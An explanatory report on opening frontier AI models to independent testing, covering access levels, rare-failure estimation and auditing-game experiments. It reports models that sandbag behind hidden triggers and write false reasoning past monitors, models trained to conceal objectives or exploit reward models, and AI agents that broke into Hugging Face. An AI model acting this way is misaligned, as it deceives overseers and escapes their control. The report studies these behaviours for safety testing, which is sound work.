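# Open access to frontier AI models for independent scientific testing

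## The proposal and the argument behind it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; Anthropic's Claude Mythos series is a current example. Before releasing such a model to customers, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. A few outside organisations and government institutes also test it when the developer gives them access. Some researchers propose that scientists at universities, non-profit groups and elsewhere should be able to test the newest models too, using questions and methods of their own choosing. They expect this to produce new ways of testing and help outsiders find risks that developers miss.

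What testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, examine its internals and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, and outsiders send requests through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers and little else. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a small set of new examples. Developers also add safeguards: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that block others, and monitors that look for misuse. Testers may want to find out whether these safeguards work, or they may want to find out what the model could do without them, in which case the safeguards interfere with the test.

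Depth of access is how much of a model a tester can see and change, ranging from only its answers to its weights and training. Breadth of access is how many people may test it, who they are, and under what conditions. A developer can grant one without the other. A public chatbot gives broad but shallow access, while three evaluators working inside the company have deep but narrow access. The proposal is mainly about breadth, though most of its proponents also want more depth.

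### Four kinds of tester

The developer knows the model best, has every version of it, and decides what to look for. But people who know a system's design and assumptions may overlook flaws that a stranger would see, according to Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation.

A selected evaluator is an outside organisation that the developer admits by agreement. OpenAI describes part of this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. For its GPT-5 model, such teams looked at long-running autonomous work, scheming, the planning of laboratory biology and offensive hacking, among other things. In November 2026 the company named four evaluators for a new round: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported,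 they may receive source code, training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), and some will work inside the company as embedded evaluators. That is deep access. But OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the team and can choose which employees the team talks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

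Government institutes are the third kind. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says independent evaluation gives a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Its access to models has depended on goodwill. In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold their models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed course in October after a British minister lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

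An independent researcher is someone whom the developer neither employs nor chooses. An evaluator selected by the developer can be honest but is not independent in this sense, though companies and journalists routinely call such evaluators "independent" or "third-party". Harrington and Vermeulen use "second party" for testing that the developer authorises and facilitates, and reserve "third party" for testing that is fully independent of it. They also point out that it is difficult to decide who counts as a researcher. European law requires affiliation with a university, an institute or a similar body, which may exclude people whose organisations also do advocacy. Many people who study the social effects of AI work at such organisations.

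### What the proposers ask for

The idea predates current models. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked for a middle ground between releasing a model publicly and keeping it closed. Under structured access, the developer keeps control of the model and gives outside researchers only the minimum access their work requires, to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

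In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta for a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith testers from account bans and legal action. The companies already offered AI models to the public. But according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, their rules against misuse also prohibited what testers have to do, such as provoking a model into producing misleading content.

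Harrington and Vermeulen went further five months later. They reviewed the access that six developers offered, using interviews and published policies, and concluded that the developers act as gatekeepers who can favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens their business less. Seven of their eight recommendations are for companies:

- subsidised API access;
- a fast appeals process for researchers whose accounts the company suspends;
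- a safe harbour;
- stable, clearly labelled model versions, so that a second team can repeat an experiment on the same model;
- deeper access through a vetted programme;
- support for collecting data from volunteers, including data on how people use the models;
- regular transparency reports.

The eighth, for policymakers, is closest to the current proposal. It is an access programme with an independent mediator, so the company would no longer choose the testers.

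The restricted releases of 2026 made the demand more pressing. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from the public and gave it to roughly 50 organisations. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, responded by calling for "funded access for academic and civil-society researchers", internationally coordinated auditing and compulsory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. The request is limited, since the essay says that sharing information need not mean making such models widely available.

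The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that researchers need the data, code, checkpoints and evaluations behind a model as well as its outputs. Ai2 publishes all of these for its own Olmo models. In one of its examples, outside researchers studied Olmo 3 with access to both its training data and its intermediate checkpoints. They found that a model can seem to have improved more than it really has if its training data contains reworded benchmark questions. They could not have done this through an API alone. Olmo is not a frontier model, though, so the example shows what full openness makes possible but not what it would reveal about the newest commercial systems.

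In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) calls instead for "model access parity", meaning a small gap between the models that a frontier company's employees can use and the models that outsiders can use. These outsiders are safety researchers, auditors, forecasters, grant-makers, academic laboratories, people who build defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and perhaps some government bodies. Nardo explicitly excludes the general public, but thinks things would probably go better if the public had similar access too, and treats that as a separate question.

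Nardo's main reason also concerns using AI to get work done rather than testing it. Nardo argues that outside groups could direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour at useful projects, but will fall behind if they have to work with older models. Nardo guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and that as progress accelerates this lag could raise the insiders' productivity advantage from twofold to sixtyfold. Those figures are forecasts that rely on one model of AI progress. A commenter under the post noted that studying a model requires other things, such as fine-tuning and a view of its internals. The commenter thought access for study was about as important as access for use.

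The latest of these demands comes from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members take no money from large technology companies. Its *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) calls for laws that protect access to data and APIs, and for research funding and infrastructure free of industry influence. The coalition's members worry about deepfakes, biased decisions and the safety of children, and it complains that money is going to speculative long-term threats instead. Nardo is writing for people who work on those threats. So the proposers disagree about which risks outsiders should look for, which is relevant to their case.

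### Six premises

For all these differences, the case for letting researchers at large test the newest models rests on six premises:

1. Developers and their chosen evaluators leave some risks unfound.
2. Outside researchers can devise tests that find those risks.
3. Lack of access is what stops them.
4. Many testers find things that a few do not.
5. Outsiders can publish their findings, and somebody acts on them.
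6. The gain exceeds the danger.

If premise 1 is false, outsiders would only confirm what developers already know. That would still have some value, because Harrington and Vermeulen give external researchers two jobs, spotting new risks and verifying developers' claims, and the second would remain. The essay on Schneier on Security complains partly about verification, noting that Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with 89 per cent of the severity ratings Mythos gave to bugs, but did not report how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Few people in the industry claim that present testing catches everything. OpenAI said, in the statement ITPro quoted, that its four evaluators might "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

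Apollo Research, one of the four, had been blunter a few weeks before. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. But Apollo proposes employee-level access for embedded evaluators, a role it is moving into itself. Premise 1 therefore supports deeper access for a few people just as well as it supports access for many.

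Premise 2 would fail if nobody has a method that would expose the remaining risks, or if the method works only with the staff and computing power of a large company. When OpenAI invited safety researchers in late 2024 to apply for early access to its next models, it said it hoped they would bring fresh perspectives and develop new evaluations (OpenAI, *Early access for safety testing*). After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers went into OpenAI to investigate. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, afterwards admitted to a lack of good approaches for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together, Mother Jones reported. This illustrates the first problem, since the investigators had access but lacked a method. A defender of the proposal would reply that a missing method is a reason to have more people working on one.

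If premise 3 is false, something other than access is holding researchers back, and opening the models would change little. Nardo lists five causes of the gap between insiders and outsiders: the company never releases its best model, releases it late, adds safeguards, charges more than outsiders can afford, or does not let them fine-tune it. Nardo expected safeguards to matter little, but several researchers replied that refusals were already blocking their work. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 72 per cent of independent AI researchers called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. This is only weak support for the premise, because the coalition campaigns for access and surveyed its own members, and transparency is a broader complaint than access. The coalition also says that money is the pressure its researchers face most consistently. If lack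 of money limits them more than lack of access, access without funding would not help much.

Premise 3 also fails if researchers don't need the newest model, a possibility the proposers discuss less. If an open-weight model from six months earlier has the same faults, a researcher can find them there, with deeper access than any company would give her.

Premise 4 includes the words "at large". Without them, the sensible response to missed risks would be to pick a few good evaluators and give them deeper access, as Apollo wants. Schneier on Security argues for the wider group on grounds of expertise. Mythos, working alone, is probably weakest on software unlike its training material, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply what the model lacks, so testers need that knowledge too, and fifty companies do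 not have all of it. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, cites open-source software as a precedent, since a dispersed community of developers can spot bugs there, but it concedes that a single company "may or may not be better" at this.

Suppose each tester has a one-in-ten chance of finding a certain flaw. If ten of them search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten run the same benchmark in the same way, the chance stays near 10 per cent. Adding testers helps only to the extent that they test differently, so it matters that the coalition and Nardo's safety groups are worried about different things.

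Premise 5 concerns what happens after someone discovers a flaw. If it is false, the flaw goes unreported, or the company reads about it and changes nothing. Developers listen to the evaluators they select, but those evaluators depend on the developers' permission; a specialist quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that they "have to stay on their good side". Independent researchers are not obligated to the company, but it can ignore them. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who supported the 2024 letter, told the press that outsiders had an effect only through "gotcha" moments, when they publicly exposed a company's failings.

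Even if all of this is true, premise 6 could still be false, and then the models should stay closed. Each additional tester might misuse a model or have their login stolen, and a tester who needs the safeguards switched off needs the version an attacker would want most. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in a single letter for independent oversight of frontier models and for developers to keep new models off external networks at first, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They evidently thought outside scrutiny and tight containment were compatible, though containment does limit how many people can take part in the scrutiny.

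The Stimson Center answers that containment achieves little, since by one estimate open models trail the frontier by only six to nine months, after which anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities. If so, early access adds only the harm that people do in those months. The benefit is also smaller, because researchers could study an equivalent open model once those months had passed. Early access would still let them learn about a risk sooner, which could be very valuable if the risk does its damage early.

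Nardo lists the downsides of access parity, and ways to reduce them, as open questions. The answers will probably depend on how access is given. Letting a hundred vetted university groups use a monitored API and offering the weights as a free download would both be wide access, but premise 6 could easily hold for the first and not the second.

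## How deep access goes, and what each level lets a tester do

A tester with black-box access can send a model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities from which it picks its words. White-box access lets the tester read the internal calculations in full, change them, and retrain the model however she likes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the three terms this way.

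Other researchers divide the levels differently. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) uses the middle term only for methods that use word probabilities, whereas Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning. They count access to a model without refusal training as black-box, although ordinary customers don't get such a model. Two testers who both report "black-box access" may therefore have had different kinds of access, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

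### What each item adds

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, usually with some randomness. If the model refuses a dangerous request, a tester who sees only the text can't tell whether a harmful reply had one chance in three or one in a billion. She can work this out from token probabilities, which APIs usually return as logarithms ("log-probabilities"). They also make ordinary tests less noisy, so she needs fewer samples for a reliable result. Control over how the model picks tokens is useful too, because a model set to always pick the most likely one never shows its less likely answers.

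**Visible reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can show testers the raw text or withhold it. The raw text helps a tester tell a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back, but it can also mislead her. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which frontier models underperformed on purpose and wrote false reasoning to cover it. In 16 to 36 per cent of cases, the models got past the monitors that read their reasoning.

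**A version without safeguards** combines a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with a separate switch that turns off the filters around the model. Together they let a tester see what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The depth of access is a poor guide to its danger. Charnock and colleagues class both kinds of access as black-box because the tester still only sends and reads text, but they also give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack.

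**Activations** are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. A tester can train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and predicts, for example, whether the model is answering deceptively. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to keep a secret, in one case the user's gender. When the user asked about their gender, the model refused to answer, but its activations during the refusal carried a strong signal for "female". (The paper states that its illustrations are cherry-picked.) A tester who can also change activations can switch off one part of the model and see which behaviour disappears, or push the model towards honesty and compare the answers.

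**Gradients.** A gradient shows how a small change to each number in a calculation would change the result. Developers use gradients to train models. A tester can use them to search for inputs that make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing.

**Fine-tuning** can bring out abilities that no prompt reaches, so it gives the tester a better idea of the most the model could do. With basic access, she supplies example answers for the model to imitate. Deeper access also lets her write the loss function, the formula that determines what the training rewards and penalises.

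**A version that stays fixed** is necessary for a second team to repeat an experiment, though it gives no deeper view of the model. It also lets outsiders rerun a developer's own tests and see whether the developer reported only its best runs.

### Rare failures

Token probabilities matter most for failures too rare to turn up in a test. Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model fails less than about once in a thousand uses. If people use it 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to about 100,000 times a day.

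The true number may be zero, but to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, she would need to run 300 million tests without a failure. Even then, the calculation assumes that her prompts resemble the ones people send, and attackers choose theirs to cause failures.

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026), so a one-in-a-million failure would occur thousands of times daily. Testers also can't measure how rare a behaviour is by sampling if its probability is much smaller than one divided by the number of samples. They will nearly always observe a rate of zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024).

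For one specified answer there is a short cut. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If a harmful answer has five tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one attempt. A tester who can only sample would need about three million attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the interface lets her score text that she supplies, she can get all five probabilities by running the answer through the model once. Some APIs return probabilities only for the tokens the model chose, or for the few most likely ones at each step, and a rare answer may well begin with a token that isn't among them.

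Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this short cut on Anthropic's models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. One of their targets was a fixed sentence on how to make chlorine gas. They warn that the sentence's probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions, because the model can put the same information in other words. Each wording has its own probability, and the total risk is the sum of them. If 10,000 wordings each had a one-in-a-million chance, the model would give the information away in 1 per cent of its answers, but a tester who computed only one of them would report a risk 10,000 times smaller. Her figure would be exact for the sentence she chose but only a lower limit for the behaviour she cares about. It would also leave out every kind of bad answer she didn't think of.

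The figure also applies only to a single prompt. To extend the estimate to other prompts, Jones and colleagues computed the probability for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, fitted a line to the trend among the ten riskiest, and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and were too low 34 per cent of the time. A developer could plan around errors of that size, but the forecasts assume that the later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

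Activations can help a tester estimate how often a model gives a bad answer when that answer can be worded in many ways. Liu and colleagues have the model begin many answers to the same prompt and pause them at intervals. They group the unfinished answers by their activations, which carry early signs of whether the finished answer will be unsafe. Then they copy answers in the rare groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting each answer's weight so that the groups still count in proportion to their real probability. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that a scoring model judges to be bad. They prove that it is right on average however the answers are grouped, and that better grouping reduces the number of answers needed. Internal access therefore mostly saves sampling here, and the result still depends on what the scoring model recognises as bad.

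Some other estimators that use activations treat them as statistically independent after rescaling. The activations are often not independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the resulting estimates for rare events tend to be too high.

### The research API and the access levels

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager made the first detailed attempt to work out which of these items outside researchers need. They sorted access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and background material such as training data. Then they reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers.

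Of the 37 papers from industry, 26 studied a model built by the researchers' own organisation. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models and five used an API. The search started from the publications of five AI laboratories and followed citations, so the sample leans towards the topics those laboratories care about. But the difference is large, and it is consistent with the interviews. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that lack of access often decided whether they did a project at all. One wanted to study how models behave after fine-tuning but could not find a practical way to fine-tune a suitable model.

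Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager illustrate the problem with an author whose published work attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers. After publication, the author learned from several sources that the developer had not trained this model that way, so the explanation was wrong, though the observations still held.

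Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a "research API" with five features beyond those of a commercial one:

- information about each model's size, fine-tuning and training data;
- the scores behind each token, and a choice of sampling rules;
- old versions that stay available after newer ones come out;
- fine-tuning, at least in the basic form;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

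They left out access to weights and activations because they thought it was too sensitive and the methods that use it were still immature. Developers would give the more sensitive features only to researchers they had reason to trust.

Charnock and colleagues had a narrower aim, which was to create a common vocabulary for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for such evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues' scheme combines three dimensions (access to the model, information about it, and time) into access levels AL1 to AL3. Information covers the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and the model's safeguards.

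| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Requests and answers; raw reasoning; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; filters on or off | Also fine-tuning on the tester's own data, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Also full access to activations, gradients and token scores; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct tests of the filters |
| **Information** | Sensitive topics in the training data; system prompt and tools; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Also the methods behind internal tests, tool configurations and sampling settings | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
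| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The dimensions affect one another. An evaluator with a week to work can't make much use of extensive background information, whereas log-probabilities help her reach a firm result sooner. But more of one dimension doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, are very hard to find from its answers, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set. Time was often the scarcest of the three. Outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

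Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They think developers could offer AL2 now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access, so they based the case for AL3 on work with open models. They had only public information about what access evaluators receive, and they acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

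The levels also group kinds of access that developers grant separately. Some commercial APIs have offered token probabilities and a form of fine-tuning, both AL2 items, to customers who could never get the helpful-only model that belongs to AL1. The scheme also suits a short engagement before release better than open-ended science. None of the three levels includes a model version that stays fixed for years, which was one of the five features of the research API. That may not matter much to an evaluator with a deadline, but a university group could lose a year-long study without a fixed version.

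### Experiments that compare levels

Researchers can test whether deeper access helps testers find more by hiding something in a model and giving testers different tools to look for it, an exercise called an auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without this data failed.

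So background information mattered most, and the black-to-white scale leaves it out. This supports treating information as a separate dimension, as Charnock and colleagues do. But only one team worked without the data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. A real developer's training data is also far larger, and the relevant documents may not be easy to find in it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, code-named Cedar and Oak, scored below their real ability unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden switches into Greek, to make them look suspicious. A blue team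 of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the activations, but not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for release. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but they also fired on the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them.

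For the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. This time it judged two of the five models correctly. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single correct answer, which showed that it had been underperforming, and the team also cleared one of the honest models. But it dropped its earlier, correct verdict on Oak. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team had run out of time to train on those.

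Going from one to two is a small gain, and part of it may come from the extra hours. Analysis after the game produced a more useful result: training on one correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which no prompt had done reliably. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Fine-tuning was therefore better for finding out what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release mostly needs to know what it can do.

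Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, including those from a trial game, are too few for reliable detection rates. They also note that the red team trained the models directly to sandbag. Sandbagging that arose on its own might be easier to catch, because the model might reason about it openly, but it might also be harder to remove with fine-tuning.

Games with human auditors are slow and can't be repeated once the auditors know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, made-up citations or a preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of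 each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. One has the target model continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0 per cent), another has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2 per cent), and the third supplies the opening words of its answer (51.6 per cent). None of the three requires seeing the target's internals.

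The white-box tools did less well. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained harder not to confess. One tool, which steers activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent, apparently because the steered models produced false confessions that misled the agent. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

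Sheshadri and colleagues call their three best tools black-box, but these tools need more access than a chat window gives. The developer must let the tester send raw text or write part of the model's turn, which chat products don't normally allow. The same tools without the second AI model did no better than plain chat, so skill in using a given level of access mattered as much as the level. White-box methods may also be better than these results suggest. The agent often got the right clue from a white-box tool but failed to draw the right conclusion, and a human expert might have done better. Fine-tuning, the method that worked best against sandbagging, was not among the tools. On the other hand, the white-box tools did worse than the black-box ones even though the test probably favoured them. Researchers had trained each of these behaviours into the model deliberately and narrowly, which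 probably leaves clearer traces inside it than a fault that developed by accident.

### Which questions need depth

In the two later experiments, prompts failed against sandbagging but did best in *AuditBench*, probably because the testers were looking for different things. A flattering or biased model shows its bias in its answers once the tester finds the right prompt, so more and better prompts help. A model that imitates a weaker one produces nothing unusual, so the tester has to change the model to see its full ability.

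Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that the access researchers needed varied by field. Researchers who measured what models do could do much of their work with plain sampling, if they could automate it and afford enough of it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make a model behave as its users and developers intend, mostly needed to fine-tune. Those who studied how models resist attack needed fine-tuning and gradients, and often looked at token probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, needed nearly every kind of access. One interviewee expected simple tests to become inadequate as systems grew more capable and the range of possible bad behaviour widened. Sandbagging is one example, because a behavioural test gives the wrong answer if the model behaves differently when tested.

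The interviews also show that deep access and access to the newest model are separate needs. Seven of the twelve researchers brought up abilities that appear only in the largest models. To study those, they needed the newest model, but often only its answers and some smaller related models for comparison. Interpretability researchers needed full access, but their methods worked mainly on small models, so being shut out of closed frontier models limited them little at the time. One researcher described a case in between. GPT-4 had no trouble when told to let x and y stand for particular words, but the large open models of the day struggled, so the researcher doubted it was worth looking for the mechanism in a model that could hardly do the task.

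An API that let hundreds of outside scientists query a fixed version of the newest model would give them much of what they need to study how it treats teenagers or whether it invents citations. To study rare failures, they would also need token probabilities for text they supply themselves. To find out whether the model has a hidden dangerous ability, they would probably need to fine-tune it, and to explain where a behaviour comes from, they would need some of its training data.

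## Who can use the newest models, and on what terms

An API with all of those features would do little for science at large if only ten people could log in. Access depends first on whom the developer considers eligible, which may be anyone with a payment card, only staff of certain universities, or only companies on a list. Price and usage limits also matter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the company put Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026, most subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week and then had to buy credits. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo expects philanthropists to cover even rising prices for AI safety groups, provided companies don't charge a markup. A sociologist who wants to run a million test conversations is unlikely to have such a backer.

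Country can matter more than either. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, no organisation outside the United States had it. Access also depends on how long outsiders wait after a company's own staff start using a model, and on which safeguards the developer leaves on for a given user. A developer can loosen one of these conditions while tightening another. For example, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to anyone who would pay, but with the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model.

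### Open, democratised and public

This report distinguishes between "open", "public" and "democratised", which people who argue about access often use interchangeably. A model is open if anyone may take a copy of it, which in practice means open weights. It is public if it is on sale to anyone who accepts the terms. It is democratised to the extent that many kinds of people can actually use it, which depends on money, skill and location as well as permission.

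A paying chatbot subscriber uses a model that is public, and fairly democratised if the price is low and the company serves her country. The model isn't open, because she can use it only while the company lets her and only for purposes it permits. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to build anything that competes with its services, and give training a machine-learning model as an example. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post by a researcher in the field, calls this clause absurdly broad and points out that it could cover almost any AI research.

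Free chat accounts for academics make a model a little more democratised by removing the fee, but they don't make it more open. They are also less public than the paid subscription, because academics must work at certain kinds of institution to get them.

People can download open-weight models, though these are usually some months behind the best models. How widely they can be used depends on the hardware and skill they require. The largest need far more computing power than most people own. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, who uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6 27B, thinks an open model of a certain standard would be workable for an experienced developer. Once someone has a copy of an open model, no company or government can switch it off remotely.

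None of the three words describes the deep but narrow access that a handful of evaluators have inside a company. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the arrangement.

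By these definitions, most of the proposers are asking for democratised access to the newest models, and only Ai2 makes openness central. Public sale isn't enough for the others, because customers get the model late, with its safeguards on, and under terms that may forbid the research.

### Using a model and studying it

A physicist who asks ChatGPT to help write fusion software is using the model to do science. The physicist wants the best answers available and will be pleased if the company swaps in a better version overnight. But a psychologist who sends it ten thousand versions of a message from a distressed teenager, to see how its answers vary, is studying the model itself and may have to start again if the company replaces it.

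The two purposes can require quite different models. A commenter under Nardo's post recalled that around 2023 OpenAI gave outsiders the base version of GPT-4 fairly freely. A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Most outsiders didn't want it because it was much less useful for work, but it is valuable to researchers who want to know what the later training changed. The same commenter said that companies share helpful-only models less freely.

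The distinction between using a model and studying it is less clear when AI researchers use one model to study another. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents, so losing access to the best agent also slows their study of models. Still, a programme that offers a lot to a model's users can offer almost nothing to people who study the model.

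### Programmes for researchers

The largest programme, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is of this kind. It offers free accounts to 10,000 academics that summer and to 100,000 through 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the purpose as helping with research in the sciences, mathematics and engineering, "from preparing grant applications to testing hypotheses". Participants get the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, along with higher usage limits, training and more than 75 add-ons for the life sciences. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on their data.

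To qualify, a researcher must work at a selected university or college that grants degrees and does a lot of research. She must prove her affiliation, describe her research and explain how she intends to use the models. She can then invite up to four collaborators from the same institution, each of whom takes up one of the first 10,000 places. If every researcher invited four, those places would go to only 2,000 groups.

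A political scientist could use her free account to test the model by hand, as any subscriber could. But the announcement offers no API credits for automated tests, no fine-tuning, no token probabilities, no promise to keep old versions and no relaxed safeguards. The part closest to research on the model is a request for feedback on where the models are useful and where they fall short. Most of the organisations on Nardo's list of outsiders are not universities, so their staff would not qualify.

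OpenAI's figures also suggest the programme will widen use less than its size implies. About 1.3 million people already use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week. The programme's 100,000 places equal about 8 per cent of that number, and many will presumably go to people who already had an account. They will no longer have to pay and will have higher usage limits, which may matter a good deal to a poorly funded department.

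Other schemes suit the study of models better. R&D World, a trade publication, distinguishes the new programme from OpenAI's older Researcher Access Program, which gives API credits to qualifying projects. Anthropic has a similar External Researcher Access Program for work on AI safety and alignment. The US National Science Foundation has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024, mainly to share computing power and data with researchers who can't afford their own. Under trusted-access schemes, a developer checks an applicant's identity and then relaxes some safeguards.

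| Scheme | Who qualifies | What they get | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Staff of selected research universities | Free chat and coding tools with the GPT-5.6 models | Weights, internals, unreleased models |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Projects that OpenAI approves | API credits | Whatever the ordinary API does not offer |
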